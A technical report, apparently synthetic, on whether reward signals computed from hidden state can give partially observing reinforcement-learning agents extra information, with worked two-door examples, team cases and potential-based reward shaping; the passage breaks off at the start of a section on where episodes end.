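# Whether engineered reward signals can give partially observing agents information they could not otherwise use

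## What agents observe and what their rewards depend on

In reinforcement learning and automated planning, a reward is a number that scores what an agent does, and a good agent collects as much reward as possible. The agent (a robot, a program, or sometimes a person) often has only a partial view of its surroundings, while the party that computes the reward may have a much fuller one. In a warehouse, for example, each robot's sensors might cover only the aisle it is driving through, while a central controller has cameras over the whole floor. The controller computes the robots' rewards and can base them on anything the cameras show. On days when a fallen pallet blocks aisle 7, it deducts ten points from any robot that turns into that aisle. A robot in aisle 3 cannot observe whether the pallet is there, but its reward for turning into aisle 7 depends on it.

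Whether such a reward lets the robot use a fact that its sensors do not supply depends on how the reward reaches the robot. The controller's knowledge goes into computing the reward, but a penalty does not by itself let the robot observe what the controller knows. Distinguishing the cases requires some terms.

### States, observations and policies

The state is a full description of the system at one moment. In the warehouse, it is the position of every robot, pallet and order. The observation model is the rule that determines what each agent sees, given the hidden state and the actions taken. Observations can be noisy or carry no information about the state. *Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (Spaan, 2012) gives a two-state example of each: a sensor that reports the right state 80% of the time, and one that gives the same reading in both states.

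An agent's history is the sequence of its observations and its own actions so far. A policy is a rule from histories to actions, or to probabilities over actions. Some agents have no memory, so their policies can use only the latest observation. The return is the sum of the rewards over a run, usually with later rewards scaled down by a discount factor γ between 0 and 1, which gives r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + ⋯. *Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains* (Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra, 1998) interprets this discounted sum as the total reward an agent would expect if the run ended with probability 1 − γ after every step.

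Memory can greatly increase an agent's reward even when its sensors stay the same. Spaan retells an example with two states that look identical. In each state, one of two actions moves the agent to the other state and earns r, while the other action leaves it in place and earns −r. The action that moves the agent is different in each state. With r = 1 and γ = 0.9, an agent that saw the state would earn 10. An agent that reacts only to the latest observation can repeat one action forever, which earns −8 at best, or flip a coin at each step, which earns 0 on average. An agent that remembers its own actions can alternate them and earn at least 8, because its first action leaves it in the same state wherever it started.

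### Four models

In a Markov decision process (MDP), a single agent observes the full state. An MDP is a tuple (S, A, T, R, γ), where S is the set of states, A is the set of actions, T(s, a, s′) is the probability of moving from s to s′ under action a, R(s, a) is the reward function, and γ is the discount factor. The next state and the expected reward depend only on the current state and action, so knowing earlier states and actions doesn't help the agent.

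A partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP) is defined by the tuple (S, A, T, R, Ω, O, γ). It adds to a Markov decision process a set Ω of observations and an observation function O(s′, a, o), which gives the probability of observing o after action a has led to state s′. The agent receives o but never observes s′ itself.

*When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (Garrido-Merchán, 2026) describes how multi-agent models follow from these two by adding agents, removing observability, or both. In a stochastic game, (N, S, {Aᵢ}, T, {Rᵢ}, γ), every agent i in the set N sees the state and has its own action set Aᵢ and reward function Rᵢ, which may depend on every agent's actions. Since the agents' interests can conflict, in general no set of policies is best for everyone. The usual solution is a Nash equilibrium, a set of policies from which no agent gains by changing its own policy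 alone.

A decentralised POMDP, or Dec-POMDP, models a team of agents that may each be unable to see the full state. Oliehoek, Spaan and Vlassis (2008), in *Optimal and Approximate Q-value Functions for Decentralized POMDPs*, define it by a tuple that amounts to (n, S, A, T, R, Ω, O, h, b⁰): n agents, joint actions A, joint observations Ω of which each agent receives only its own part, one reward R(s, a) for the whole team, a horizon of h steps, and a probability distribution b⁰ over starting states. The warehouse is a Dec-POMDP if the robots share a single reward. Each robot has to choose its actions based on its own history, and even the robots' combined observations might not determine the state.

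In both partially observable models, the reward function has the same form as in the MDP, with the state as one of its arguments. The standard definition therefore already allows rewards to depend on facts the agent cannot observe. The policy, however, does not have access to the state. Kaelbling and colleagues split the agent into an estimator, which maintains a belief (a probability for each state), and a policy, which maps the belief to an action. The estimator updates the belief using the previous belief, the last action and the current observation, but not the reward.

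The agent can therefore plan only with an average reward. Baisero and Amato (2021), in *Reconciling Rewards with Predictive State Representations*, write it as R(h, a) = E[R(s, a) | h], the expected reward of action a over the states still possible after history h. If the pallet blocks aisle 7 on one day in ten and a robot's history gives no sign of whether it is there, the robot plans every day with an expected penalty of one point instead of the actual ten or zero.

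### Whether received rewards belong to the history

All this assumes that the agent learns nothing from the reward itself, and the literature is inconsistent on this point. Spaan's diagram of a POMDP shows the agent receiving the reward along with the observation, but the formula for updating the belief doesn't use the reward.

Oliehoek and colleagues state that agents in a Dec-POMDP do not observe their immediate rewards, because a reward could reveal something about the state that the observations leave out, and the observations are supposed to contain all the information the agents have. In a standard test problem for the model, two agents stand before two doors with a tiger behind one of them. If they open the wrong door, the tiger attacks and they incur a penalty, but neither agent observes the attack or the penalty, and the episode continues. Oliehoek and colleagues concede that it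 would arguably be more natural to let the agents notice the tiger.

Baisero and Amato likewise argue that, for single agents, rewards are a construct for ranking behaviour, while states and observations are part of the environment. They note that it is not uncommon for rewards to be available in training but not in use. They object to earlier models that included rewards in the observable history, because an agent can infer the hidden state from them, which is not generally allowed when solving a POMDP.

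Work on learning tends to include the reward in what the agent observes. *Unraveling the Complexity of Memory in RL Agents* (2024) defines the history as a sequence of triples of observation, action and reward. *Counterfactual equivalence for POMDPs, and underlying deterministic environments* (2018) treats the reward as a component of the observation. In *Causal Reinforcement Learning using Observational and Interventional Data* (2021), however, the reward is a function of the observation, so receiving it would give the agent no further information.

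In the standard POMDP model, actions depend on past observations and actions, but in learning they sometimes depend on past rewards too. Sinha and Mahajan, in *Agent-state based policies in POMDPs* (2024), complain that the literature does not sufficiently highlight this difference, and they write of the learning literature that "it is always implicitly assumed that the observations include the rewards as well". "Always" is a little strong, since in *Sublinear Regret for Learning POMDPs* (2021), the agent does not know its reward because it does not know the state. But the assumption is common enough to mislead someone who moves between the two literatures. Sinha and Mahajan add that including the rewards would not fundamentally change their results, which seems right for results about how learning algorithms converge. The choice matters a lot, however, when asking what an agent can learn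 from a reward, because one convention excludes rewards from the agent's information by definition while the other includes them. It is cleaner to keep rewards out of the history and count any reward value that reaches an acting agent as an additional observation.

### Four ways a reward can reach an agent

A reward can serve purely as an objective for ranking policies. An engineer or a planning program works out which policy has the highest expected return and loads it into the warehouse robots, which receive no rewards while they work. Oliehoek and colleagues describe Dec-POMDPs this way. Planning is central and uses the whole model, while the separate agents carry out the policy. Only the expected reward matters, and the planner can calculate it in advance. Oliehoek and colleagues do not even assume that anyone can observe the actual reward when the episode is over. Kazemipour, Parisi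 and colleagues (2025) make a similar point in *Model-Based Exploration in Monitored Markov Decision Processes*, using the example of a human supervisor who hands out rewards. If the supervisor leaves the room, the agent stops seeing rewards, but its task stays the same because the supervisor would have given the same rewards by staying.

As a training signal, the reward adjusts the policy during learning and is absent when the policy is in use. Q-learning, one of the simplest learning algorithms, shows the mechanics. It keeps a table Q(z, a) of estimated returns for each action a in each situation z that the agent can tell apart. In the version that Sinha and Mahajan describe for POMDPs, each step of experience changes one entry:

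Q(z, a) ← Q(z, a) + α [R + γ max Q(z′, a′) − Q(z, a)]

Here α is a step size, z′ is the situation that follows, and the maximum runs over the next actions a′. The reward R may depend on the hidden state, and this update is the only place where it enters. Once training is over the robot looks up its current z and takes the action with the largest entry, and that lookup does not involve R. (A robot whose table goes on changing while it works is a different matter. Its later actions then depend on the rewards it has recently received.)

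When the reward is an observation, the agent receives its values while acting and can base later actions on them. If the robot turns into aisle 7 and loses ten points, it can use that loss to choose its next move. Kazemipour and colleagues call it a tenet of reinforcement learning that the agent always observes its rewards, and they study what happens when it does not. In their model the environment generates a reward at every step, and a separate process, the monitor, shows the agent either the true value or a blank. The agent does see the state, so the model is roughly the reverse of a POMDP. *Beyond Optimism* (2024) gives a small example in which an agent can press a button to switch the monitor on, after which it sees its rewards but is penalized for doing so. The optimal policy is to walk to the last cell with the monitor off and collect a reward the agent never sees. "Receiving a reward"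 can thus mean that the reward counts towards the agent's score or that the agent observes its value, and the first can happen without the second.

Lastly, the reward can be an announcement, from which the agent learns how the controller will compute rewards, before or separately from receiving any. If the same notice goes up every morning, reading "ten points off for entering aisle 7 while it is blocked", the agent can't tell from it whether the aisle is blocked today. But a controller might check the cameras first and post "ten points off for entering aisle 7" only on days when the aisle is blocked. An agent that knows how the controller picks its rules could infer from this notice that the aisle is blocked.

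These routes can overlap. A human picker in the same warehouse might read the bonus scheme at the start of a shift, watch the bonuses come in on a handheld screen, and change habits over several months. An argument about one route may not hold for the others.

### The test

The warehouse owner presumably wants orders shipped and does not care about penalty points, so the designer's objective might be orders shipped per hour. The designer's objective is the original measure of success, by which the owner finally judges the agents' behaviour. The engineered reward is the reward the agents actually get, including the penalty for aisle 7. It may match the objective, add terms to it or replace it. It is also a central reward when the party that computes it has access to the full state or to every agent's data, as the controller does.

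J(π) is the expected return of policy π under the designer's objective, and J* is the highest J achievable by any policy that the observation model allows. Sinha and Mahajan define the same quantity for a single agent, as the best performance over all policies that depend on the history of observations and actions. The test of an engineered reward is whether it lets the agents score higher than J* on the designer's objective.

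An agent that sees the full state may or may not be able to do better than J*. *What should be observed for optimal reward in POMDPs?* (2024) describes a POMDP as an MDP whose policies must make the same decision whenever the observations have been the same. Restricting the choice of policies cannot improve the best result, so J* is at most what an agent that sees the full state could achieve. If some policy based on observations already does as well as that, extra information cannot improve the result. In the warehouse, this would happen if the quickest route avoided aisle 7 anyway.

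An engineered reward has given agents information beyond their observations only if they end up above J*. This standard is deliberately strict. Agents often fall well short of J* because they learn slowly or are stuck in a poor equilibrium, and an engineered reward that moves them from a bad policy to a good one may be very valuable without meeting the standard. A higher engineered score doesn't count either, because a controller could add a hundred points to every reward without increasing the number of orders moved.

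J* must also reflect the agents' actual limits. For a team, it is the best value over joint policies in which each robot acts on its own history, because pooling the histories would set J* too high. For agents without memory, the policies considered must include randomised ones. Sinha and Mahajan give a three-state example in which an agent that observes and remembers nothing does best by choosing one of its two actions with probability of about 0.39, rather than always choosing the same one. If J* were calculated only over fixed actions, a reward that merely led this agent to randomise would seem to give it information.

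Finally, J* is based only on the original observations. It excludes reward values even if the agents receive them while acting, however the history is defined elsewhere. *Unraveling the Complexity of Memory in RL Agents* includes rewards in the history. Under a definition like that, anything the agents learned from the rewards would raise J* too, so no reward could pass the test.

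## A two-door problem worked in numbers

A prize is equally likely to be behind the left or the right door of a room. An agent gets one sensor reading, "left" or "right", which is correct 85% of the time. It then either opens one door, for a reward of +10 if the prize is there and −10 if it isn't, or leaves for a reward of 0. This is a simpler relative of the tiger problem that Kaelbling and colleagues use to explain POMDPs. In the tiger problem, the reward is +10 for opening one door and −100 for opening the other, which has a tiger behind it. The agent can also listen any number of times, for a reward of −1 each time, with a sensor that is also 85% accurate. The two-door problem, its variants and all the calculations on them are original to this report.

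Suppose the agent assigns probability p to the prize being on the left. Opening the left door is worth 10p − 10(1 − p) = 20p − 10 on average, and opening the right door is worth 10 − 20p. The better door is worth |20p − 10|, which is never less than the 0 the agent gets for leaving.

- Without the sensor, p = 0.5 and the best value is 0.
- With the sensor, p becomes 0.85 or 0.15, and the best value is 7 either way.
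- With full knowledge, p is 1 or 0 and the best value is 10.

The sensor is therefore worth 7, and full knowledge would be worth another 3. *Leveraging the Value of Information in POMDP Planning* (Laouar, Ho and Sunberg, 2026) defines the value of information as a similar difference, between an agent that uses its observations and one that plans without them, and shows that it is never negative. The best achievable value is a convex function of the belief (here it is V-shaped, with its lowest point at p = 0.5), so its average over the beliefs an observation might produce is at least its value at the average belief.

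A deterministic policy in this problem picks one of three actions for each of two readings, so there are nine such policies. Following the sensor earns 7 and doing the opposite earns −7. Opening the left door after a "left" reading and leaving otherwise earns 3.5. Any policy that ignores the reading earns 0. The best value achievable from the observations, J*, is therefore 7.

### A bonus that the agent never receives

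Before the agent chooses, a central party that can see the prize now adds a bonus of +0.01 if the prize is on the left and −0.01 if it is on the right. Suppose first that the bonus only goes into the agent's score. *The Complexity of Approximating the Value in Revealing POMDPs* (Asadi, Chatterjee and Lurie, 2026) treats every reward this way. The bonus then averages 0.5 × 0.01 − 0.5 × 0.01 = 0 under every policy, so all nine policies keep their values and the best is still worth 7.

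A bonus that depends on the agent's action can do worse than this one, which is the same whatever the agent does. Suppose the central party fines the agent 50 for opening the empty door. Following the sensor now scores 0.85 × 10 − 0.15 × 60 = −0.5, so the agent does better to leave. Its score on the designer's objective then falls from 7 to 0. The fine depends on which door is empty, which the agent does not know, and its only effect is to make the agent leave.

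Behind both results is an identity that holds in any POMDP. Write Hₜ for the history at step t, Sₜ for the hidden state and Aₜ for the action. The expected return of a policy is a sum of terms γᵗE[R(Sₜ, Aₜ)], and each expectation can be taken in two stages, first over the states that are possible given the history and action, and then over histories and actions:

E[R(Sₜ, Aₜ)] = E[ E[R(Sₜ, Aₜ) | Hₜ, Aₜ] ]

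The agent chooses its action from the history alone, perhaps with some randomness of its own. Once the history is known, the action therefore carries no further information about the state, an independence that *Causal Reinforcement Learning using Observational and Interventional Data* also notes for the standard POMDP setting. The inner expectation is then

E[R(s, a) | h, a] = Σₛ P(s | h) R(s, a)

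The probabilities P(s | h) do not depend on the policy, because the history already includes the actions taken. The inner expectation is therefore the average reward R(h, a) from the previous section, and replacing R(s, a) with R(h, a) does not change any policy's expected return.

In the two-door problem, this means that the designer could replace the rewards of +10 and −10 with a fixed 7 for opening the door that the sensor indicates and −7 for opening the other. All nine policies would keep their values. The fixed rewards use only the sensor reading, which the agent already has. So, as an objective, a reward computed from the hidden state can always be replaced by one computed from the agent's own history. Kaelbling and colleagues concede that such a reward may seem strange, since the agent appears to earn it merely for believing that it is in a good state. They answer that the beliefs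 come from a correct model of the world, so averaging the reward over them gives the true expected reward.

The swap preserves only average rewards. Giving a fixed reward of 7 removes the risk of losing 10, which would matter to a risk-averse agent, and could also speed up learning by removing noise. Neither effect changes which policy has the highest expected return.

### Why no engineered reward can beat J*

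The identity compares rewards with each other. The limit on the designer's objective needs even less. Let Π be the set of policies that the agent can follow, and let the engineered reward be anything at all. The agent ends up with some policy π from Π. Since J* is the highest value of J over Π,

J(π) ≤ J*

The proof makes no assumption about how the designer computes the reward, so it covers rewards based on the hidden state, on other agents' data or on events that have not happened yet. It also covers potential-based shaping, in which the bonus is a difference between the scores of successive states. It does assume that the engineered reward does not change Π or how the environment works.

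Rewarding an agent for gathering information doesn't get around the limit either. In the tiger problem, the best policy already accepts a penalty to listen, because a better-informed choice of door brings in more reward later. *Value of Information and Reward Specification in Active Inference and POMDPs* (Wei, 2024) studies planners that act as if they will never update their beliefs and so undervalue listening. It proves that adding a reward for expected information gain can narrow the gap between such a planner and the best policy, though the added reward can also distract the agent from its task. The added reward helps by correcting poor planning, and the agent still can't do better than the best policy.

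Changing the sensors is different because it changes Π. *What should be observed for optimal reward in POMDPs?* gives the example of an agent that starts at random in one of eight cells of a 3 × 3 grid and has to reach the ninth. If it can identify every cell, it needs 2.25 steps on average. Two well-placed sensors also achieve 2.25, but placing them in other cells can raise the best average to 2.75. The reward is the same in every case and penalizes each step equally. With the sensors in those worse cells, no change to the reward could bring the average below 2.75.

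### What changes when the agent receives the bonus

Suppose instead that the agent sees the ±0.01 before it chooses a door and knows what it means. It opens the left door after +0.01 and the right door after −0.01, and earns 10 every time. The gain of three points comes entirely from the sign of the bonus, not its size.

The identity above fails once the agent acts on the bonus, because its action is then no longer independent of the state given the sensor reading. If the reading was "left" and the agent still opens the right door, the prize must be on the right. Restoring the identity requires adding the bonus to the history, which enlarges the set of policies. Two readings and two bonus values give four situations, so there are 3⁴ = 81 deterministic policies instead of nine. The 81 include the original nine, which ignore the bonus, so the best value cannot fall. *Zero-Sum Games involving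 Teams against Teams* (Hogeboom-Burr and Yüksel, 2022) describes this as the usual argument for why more information cannot hurt a single decision-maker, and traces the general comparison of information sources to the statistician David Blackwell.

A small bonus can identify the state in the same way whenever the number of states, N, is finite. The central party can add a bonus of εk/N in state k, for any ε > 0, however small. The N values are all different, so an agent that knows the code can look up the state from the bonus. If the bonus comes before every action, the agent can do as well as one that sees the full state. The bonuses add at most ε/(1 − γ) to the discounted return, which is 0.1 for ε = 0.01 and γ = 0.9. The engineered reward can therefore be almost identical to the designer's objective and still reveal the full state to the agent.

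This depends on some conditions that are easy to overlook:

- **Timing.** In the usual order of events, a reward follows the action, so it identifies the state in which the agent has already acted. That helps with the next action only if the old state says something about the new one.
- **A known code.** An agent that doesn't know the code could learn it over many episodes, by noticing that +0.01 goes with prizes on the left. If the central party tossed a coin each day to decide which sign meant "left", there would be nothing to learn.
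- **Precision.** If the agent reads the bonus through noise with a standard deviation of 0.1, the sign of a 0.01 bonus comes out right only about 54% of the time, and the best value is practically back to 7. Raising the bonus to 0.3 brings it above 9.9. So would 900 payments of 0.01 before the choice, if their noise was independent and the agent averaged them.

Chen and Gündüz (2026), in *The Control Plant as A Communication Channel*, study the same trade-off between signal strength and cost in a control problem. Two controllers steer a noisy system towards a target that only one of them, the leader, knows. The leader adds a small coded term to its control input, and the follower decodes it from how the system moves. The follower can decode a stronger signal faster despite the noise, but a stronger signal also disturbs the system more. In their scheme, the follower's error shrinks to zero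 over time, and in simulations the total cost came close to what the pair could achieve if the follower knew the target from the start.

If a bonus reaches the agent only with probability q, the best value is 7 + 3q. Asadi and colleagues study a class of POMDPs with a similar feature, in which the controller has some chance of observing the exact state at every stage. One of their applications is a sensor that reports either the true value or nothing.

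An informative reward, however, is not always useful to the agent that receives it. *From Table to Cell (2026)*, which concerns AI systems that reason about tables, includes a proposition that if a reward carries information about the hidden state that the observation lacks, conditioning on the reward reduces the remaining uncertainty. This is true almost by definition, but less uncertainty does not always lead to a better decision. Suppose the received bonus has the right sign only 60% of the time, independently of the sensor's errors. When it agrees with the sensor, the agent's confidence rises from 85% to about 89%, and when it disagrees, the confidence falls to about 79%. In both cases the agent opens the door that the sensor indicates, and the value remains 7. The bonus would have to be right more than 85% of the time to change the agent's choice. Laouar and colleagues use this principle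 in their planning algorithm, which skips reasoning about observations where doing so would gain little.

### Lasting facts and facts redrawn each episode

When the reward is a training signal, what the agent can learn from it depends on how long the hidden fact stays the same.

Suppose the prize is always behind the left door and the agent has no sensor. Each episode has a single choice, so the Q-learning rule from the previous section reduces to Q(a) ← Q(a) + α[R − Q(a)]. With α = 0.1 and a starting value of 0, the entry for the left door is 10(1 − 0.9ⁿ) after n openings, which is about 6.5 after ten and 9.9 after 44. The entry for the right door approaches −10. After training, the agent opens the left door every time and earns 10, although it has never observed anything.

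This does not violate the limit. An agent without a sensor could always have followed the policy "open the left door", and in a world where the prize is always on the left, that policy earns 10, so J* was 10 before training began. Still, in an ordinary sense, the agent learned from its rewards where the prize was, and the trained table now stores that fact. Without it, an engineer who gave both doors even odds could not have written a policy with an expected value above 0.

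If the prize instead moves at random before each episode, an agent without the sensor averages payoffs of +10 and −10 for each door, so both entries hover around 0. It can't learn where the prize is in the current episode, however long it trains, because past episodes contain no information about that. With the sensor, the agent keeps separate entries for each reading. After a "left" reading, the entry for opening the left door approaches 7 and the entry for opening the right door approaches −7, which are again the averages R(h, a). Training on payoffs that depend on the hidden state has taught the agent how far to trust its sensor, which stays the same across episodes, but has given it no information about the prize's current location.

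A frequency can also be a lasting fact. If the prize is on the left in 70% of episodes, an agent without a sensor can learn to open the left door and earn 4 on average. Learning this frequency doesn't help an agent with the sensor. Even after a "right" reading, the prize is on the right with a probability of about 71%, so the agent should still follow the sensor, and its value remains 7.

In the tiger problem, the tiger's location is redrawn at random each time the agent opens a door, which returns the agent's belief to even odds. *Sublinear Regret for Learning POMDPs* describes a related limit in work on environments that change during learning. Algorithms that aim to match the best action in every period generally need the changes to be limited, because there is "no hope to learn" such a standard if the best action can be completely different each time.

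Whether an agent can use the ordinary payoff as information also depends on how long the fact it reveals stays true. Suppose the agent chooses a door twice, with the prize in the same place both times, and gets only one sensor reading. If it never sees its payoffs, it follows the sensor twice and earns 14 on average. If it sees the first payoff, it can work out where the prize is before the second choice and earns 7 + 10 = 17 on average. If the prize moves between choices and the agent gets a new reading, it earns 14 on average whether or not it sees the first payoff.

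### Two agents who must open the same door

With a team, it also matters who receives the bonus. Suppose two agents stand in front of the doors, each with its own 85% sensor, and the sensors' errors are independent. The team earns 10 if both agents open the door with the prize, 0 if both leave, and −10 otherwise. Neither agent observes the other's reading or action. This set-up resembles the decentralised tiger problem, which Nair, Tambe, Yokoo, Pynadath and Marsella introduced in 2003, according to *An Investigation into Mathematical Programming for Finite Horizon Decentralized POMDPs (2014)*.

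If neither agent receives a bonus, the team does best when each agent follows its own sensor. Both are right with probability 0.85² = 0.7225, so the team earns 10 × 0.7225 − 10 × 0.2775 = 4.45 on average. If the central party sends the bonus to only one agent, that agent always opens the correct door, but its partner still opens the wrong one 15% of the time, and the team averages 7. If both agents receive the bonus, the team earns 10.

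The private bonus does not help if the agents have no sensors. The informed agent knows where the prize is, but its partner has to take the same action wherever the prize is. If the partner always opens the left door, the team earns 10 half the time and loses 10 half the time, whatever the informed agent does.

| Who receives the bonus | Best team value, each with a sensor | Best team value, no sensors |
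|---|---|---|
| Neither agent | 4.45 | 0 |
| One agent | 7 | 0 |
| Both agents | 10 | 10 |

The result of zero for a private bonus depends on payoffs that penalise any failure to act together. In the decentralised tiger problem, the agents earn 20 if both open the safe door but still earn 9 if one opens it while the other listens, so an informed agent could earn the team something by acting alone.

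Part of a broadcast's benefit is coordination. If the two agents could pool their readings without any bonus, they would earn 7, the same as a single agent with one sensor, because a second reading of equal accuracy can at best cancel the first. The team would still gain 2.55 over acting separately, because its members would no longer open different doors. *A Semi-Decentralized Approach to Multiagent Control* (Al-Husseini, Kochenderfer and Wray, 2026) points out that teams with private histories and teams with shared histories can have the same underlying model and differ only in their policies and histories. The paper's own model covers the cases in between, where agents can communicate only some of the time. If a broadcast of the bonus reached both agents on half of the days and neither on the rest, the team would average (10 + 4.45)/2, or about 7.2.

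The information in a private bonus can also reach the other agent through behaviour. If the informed agent moved first and its partner could see which door it opened, the partner could copy it and the team would earn 10. The follower in Chen and Gündüz's control problem learns the target in a similar way. The partner cannot do this in the version of the decentralised tiger problem that Oliehoek and colleagues describe, because the agents cannot observe each other's actions.

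For a team with one shared reward, a wider broadcast can never lower the best achievable value, which *Truth Revelation, Information Hiding, or Misinformation (2026)* calls a classical result. Agents with separate rewards have no such guarantee. Hogeboom-Burr and Yüksel construct a game in which each of two teams tries to match a hidden number between 0 and 1, and incurs an additional cost of 2 whenever the other team matches it exactly. When neither team knows the number, both choose ½ in equilibrium and each has an expected cost of 1/6. When both know it, the only deterministic equilibrium is for both to match it exactly, and each has a cost of 2. A team could not avoid that cost by ignoring the information, because its rival would still match the number.

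## Shaped rewards when every agent sees the state

The bonus in the two-door problem depended on a fact the agent could not see. Most of the theory of added rewards concerns the opposite case, in which the agent observes the full state and a designer adds rewards to help it learn faster. Researchers call this reward shaping. Its main theorem describes a class of bonuses that never change which policies are best.

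### A bicycle that rode in circles

Randløv and Alstrøm (1998), in *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, taught an agent to balance a bicycle and then ride it to a goal. In their first experiments, they rewarded the agent for riding towards the goal but did not punish it for riding away. The agent circled its starting point at a radius of 20 to 50 metres, because it was rewarded for the part of each lap that headed towards the goal and was not punished for the rest.

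Klassen's (2016) lecture *Policy invariance under reward transformations* illustrates this problem with a row of four positions that leads to a goal. Each move along the row has a reward of −1, and the final move into the goal has a reward of 100, so the direct route totals 97. To encourage the agent to move toward the goal, the designer adds 3 to the reward for every forward move along the row. The direct route now totals 106, but a step forward and a step back together yield 3 − 1 − 1 = 1. Without discounting, an agent can exceed the direct route's total by moving back and forth enough times.

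Current algorithms fail in the same way. Khabibullaev and Dandekar (2026), in *Policy Invariance Is Not Learning Invariance*, trained agents to cross small grids, with a bonus for getting closer to the goal and no charge for moving away. Going back and forth between two neighbouring cells takes six actions, counting the turns, and earns about 2.0 in discounted bonuses if the agent never stops. Reaching the goal pays at most 1. In 20 training runs with this bonus, no agent learned the task. (These agents saw only part of the grid, but the loop pays the same whatever they see.)

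### The invariance theorem

Klassen's corridor has a simple repair, which is to charge 3 for every backward move. Shuttling then costs 2 per round trip, as it did before the designer intervened. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, proved that a general version of this repair always works. The designer gives each state s a number Φ(s), called its potential, and adds the following amount to the reward for moving from s to s′:

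F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

In the corridor, γ is 1 and the four positions have potentials of 0, 3, 6 and 9. According to the theorem, the same policies are optimal with and without the added reward. This holds for any Φ, even one that gives high potentials to bad states.

To see why, take any path s₀, s₁, s₂, … and add up the discounted bonuses along it:

(γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)) + (γ²Φ(s₂) − γΦ(s₁)) + (γ³Φ(s₃) − γ²Φ(s₂)) + ⋯

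The first bracket contributes +γΦ(s₁) and the second contributes −γΦ(s₁). The same cancellation happens at every later state, so after T steps only two terms are left:

γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀)

If γ is below 1 and the potentials are bounded, the first term shrinks to zero as the path gets longer. The total bonus is then −Φ(s₀), which depends only on the starting state. Shaping therefore changes every policy's return from a given starting state by the same amount. This preserves the ranking of policies, so near-optimal policies stay near-optimal.

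In the corridor, for example, the direct route earns 97 without the potentials and 106 with them. A route with one step back and one extra step forward earns 95 without them and 104 with them. The potentials add 9 to both routes.

A popular explanation of the theorem, that a loop can never earn a net bonus, is exact only without discounting. Wiewiora (2003) gives this explanation in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*. Khabibullaev and Dandekar calculate that a loop of L steps which starts and ends in state s earns (γᴸ − 1)Φ(s). If Φ(s) is −1, γ is 0.99 and the loop has six steps, the agent earns about +0.06. The theorem still holds because the loop also delays all the later bonuses. The agent would collect a total of 1 from s onwards without the loop, and with it collects 0.06 during the loop and 0.94 × 1 afterwards, which is again 1. An algorithm that judges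 actions by their rewards over the next few steps may still respond to the 0.06, which is one reason a bonus that leaves the best policy unchanged can still slow down learning.

### What "necessary" means here

Ng and colleagues also proved a converse. If an added reward F does not have the potential form, adding it changes the optimal policy for some transition probabilities and base rewards.

Lu, Schwartz and Givigi (2011), in *Policy Invariance under Reward Transformations for General-Sum Stochastic Games*, give a construction modelled on the original proof. It needs only three states. From s₁, the agent can go straight to the final state s₃ or take a detour through s₂. The detour earns more in bonuses than the direct route by

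Δ = F(s₁, s₂) + γF(s₂, s₃) − F(s₁, s₃)

If F has the potential form and Φ(s₃) = 0, the terms cancel and Δ is 0. If Δ is positive, let the base reward be Δ/2 for the direct route and 0 for everything else. The direct route is then better by Δ/2 without the bonus, and the detour is better by Δ/2 with it. If Δ is negative, the same base rewards make the agent switch from the detour to the direct route when the bonus is added. For example, a flat bonus of 3 per step gives Δ = 3 when γ = 1. With a base reward of 1.5 for the direct route, the direct route earns 1.5 and the detour 0 before shaping, and they earn 4.5 and 6 after it.

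The proof takes a given bonus and constructs a task that the bonus spoils, so the converse does not imply that every bonus outside the potential form does harm in every task. The flat forward bonus in the corridor would be harmless if the agent couldn't move backwards. Grześ (2017) gives another exception in *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning*. In a task that never ends, a bonus has no effect on the best policy if its average over the possible next states is the same for every state and action. The ±0.01 bonus in the two-door problem was harmless for a similar reason, as its average did not depend on what the agent did. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation* (2022) characterises all the changes to a reward that preserve the optimal policies of a given task.

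Knowledge of the particular task can therefore justify bonuses that the theorem does not cover. *Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping* (Forbes, Wang and colleagues, 2025) applies this idea to exploration bonuses, which reward an agent for visiting unfamiliar states. Such bonuses can distract an agent much as the bicycle's did. In the video game *Montezuma's Revenge*, agents tend to seek out dangerous situations because these keep producing novelty. The proposed method estimates the long-run value of each action with and without the bonus, and adjusts the bonus only where it would make a bad action look better than the best one. Forbes and colleagues prove that an ideal version, which uses the true values, preserves the optimal policies, and that some of the bonuses it allows do not fit the potential form. In their tests on *Montezuma's Revenge*, the new method improved on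 the plain exploration bonus, while three earlier methods with such guarantees did not.

### Shaping as a choice of starting values

Wiewiora explains what potential-based shaping does to a learner by comparing two Q-learning agents. The first starts with a table of zeros and receives the shaping bonus. The second receives no bonus, but each of its entries Q(s, a) starts at Φ(s). Suppose both take action a in state s, receive a reward of 1 and arrive in s′. The potentials are Φ(s) = 4 and Φ(s′) = 5, with γ = 0.9 and a step size α = 0.1. The first agent's bonus is then 0.9 × 5 − 4 = 0.5.

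| | Agent with the bonus | Agent with starting values |
|---|---|---|
| Entry for a in s, before | 0 | 4 |
| Best entry in s′, before | 0 | 5 |
| Reward used in the update | 1 + 0.5 | 1 |
| Error | 1.5 + 0.9 × 0 − 0 = 1.5 | 1 + 0.9 × 5 − 4 = 1.5 |
| Entry for a in s, after | 0.15 | 4.15 |

Both entries rise by 0.15, so the second agent's entries in state s are still 4 higher than the first agent's. Since the gap in every state stays equal to that state's potential, the same calculation applies to every later update.

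The equivalence requires that both agents have the same experience and choose actions using only the differences between the entries for a state. In the example, a leads every untried action by 0.15 in both tables, so an agent that takes the action with the highest entry makes the same choice from either table, even if it sometimes explores at random. An agent that chose each action with a probability proportional to its entry would behave differently. With two actions in state s, it would choose a every time from the first table and about 51% of the time from the second. Most common selection rules use only these differences. Agents that use one of these rules have the same probabilities for every next action, so they also face the same distribution of experience from the start.

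Wiewiora concludes that a designer with a finite table should initialize it with the potential and not change the learning algorithm. Shaping may still be useful when the states are continuous, because there is no table to initialize.

The equivalence also explains why even an ideal potential can fail to help. The natural ideal is V*, the optimal return from each state, because it makes the average shaped reward zero for the best action and negative for any other. In *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, Müller and Kudenko (2025) used this potential on a 25 × 25 grid. An agent whose table started at 0 quickly found good routes, but agents whose tables started at 1 or −1 did not converge within 100,000 steps. If the entries start too high, every untried action looks attractive, so the agent has to try them all. If they start too low, the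 first action the agent tries can look better than all the others, even if it is poor. Müller and Kudenko show that the designer can correct for this by adding a suitable constant to the potential of every state except those where an episode ends.

### Where an episode ends

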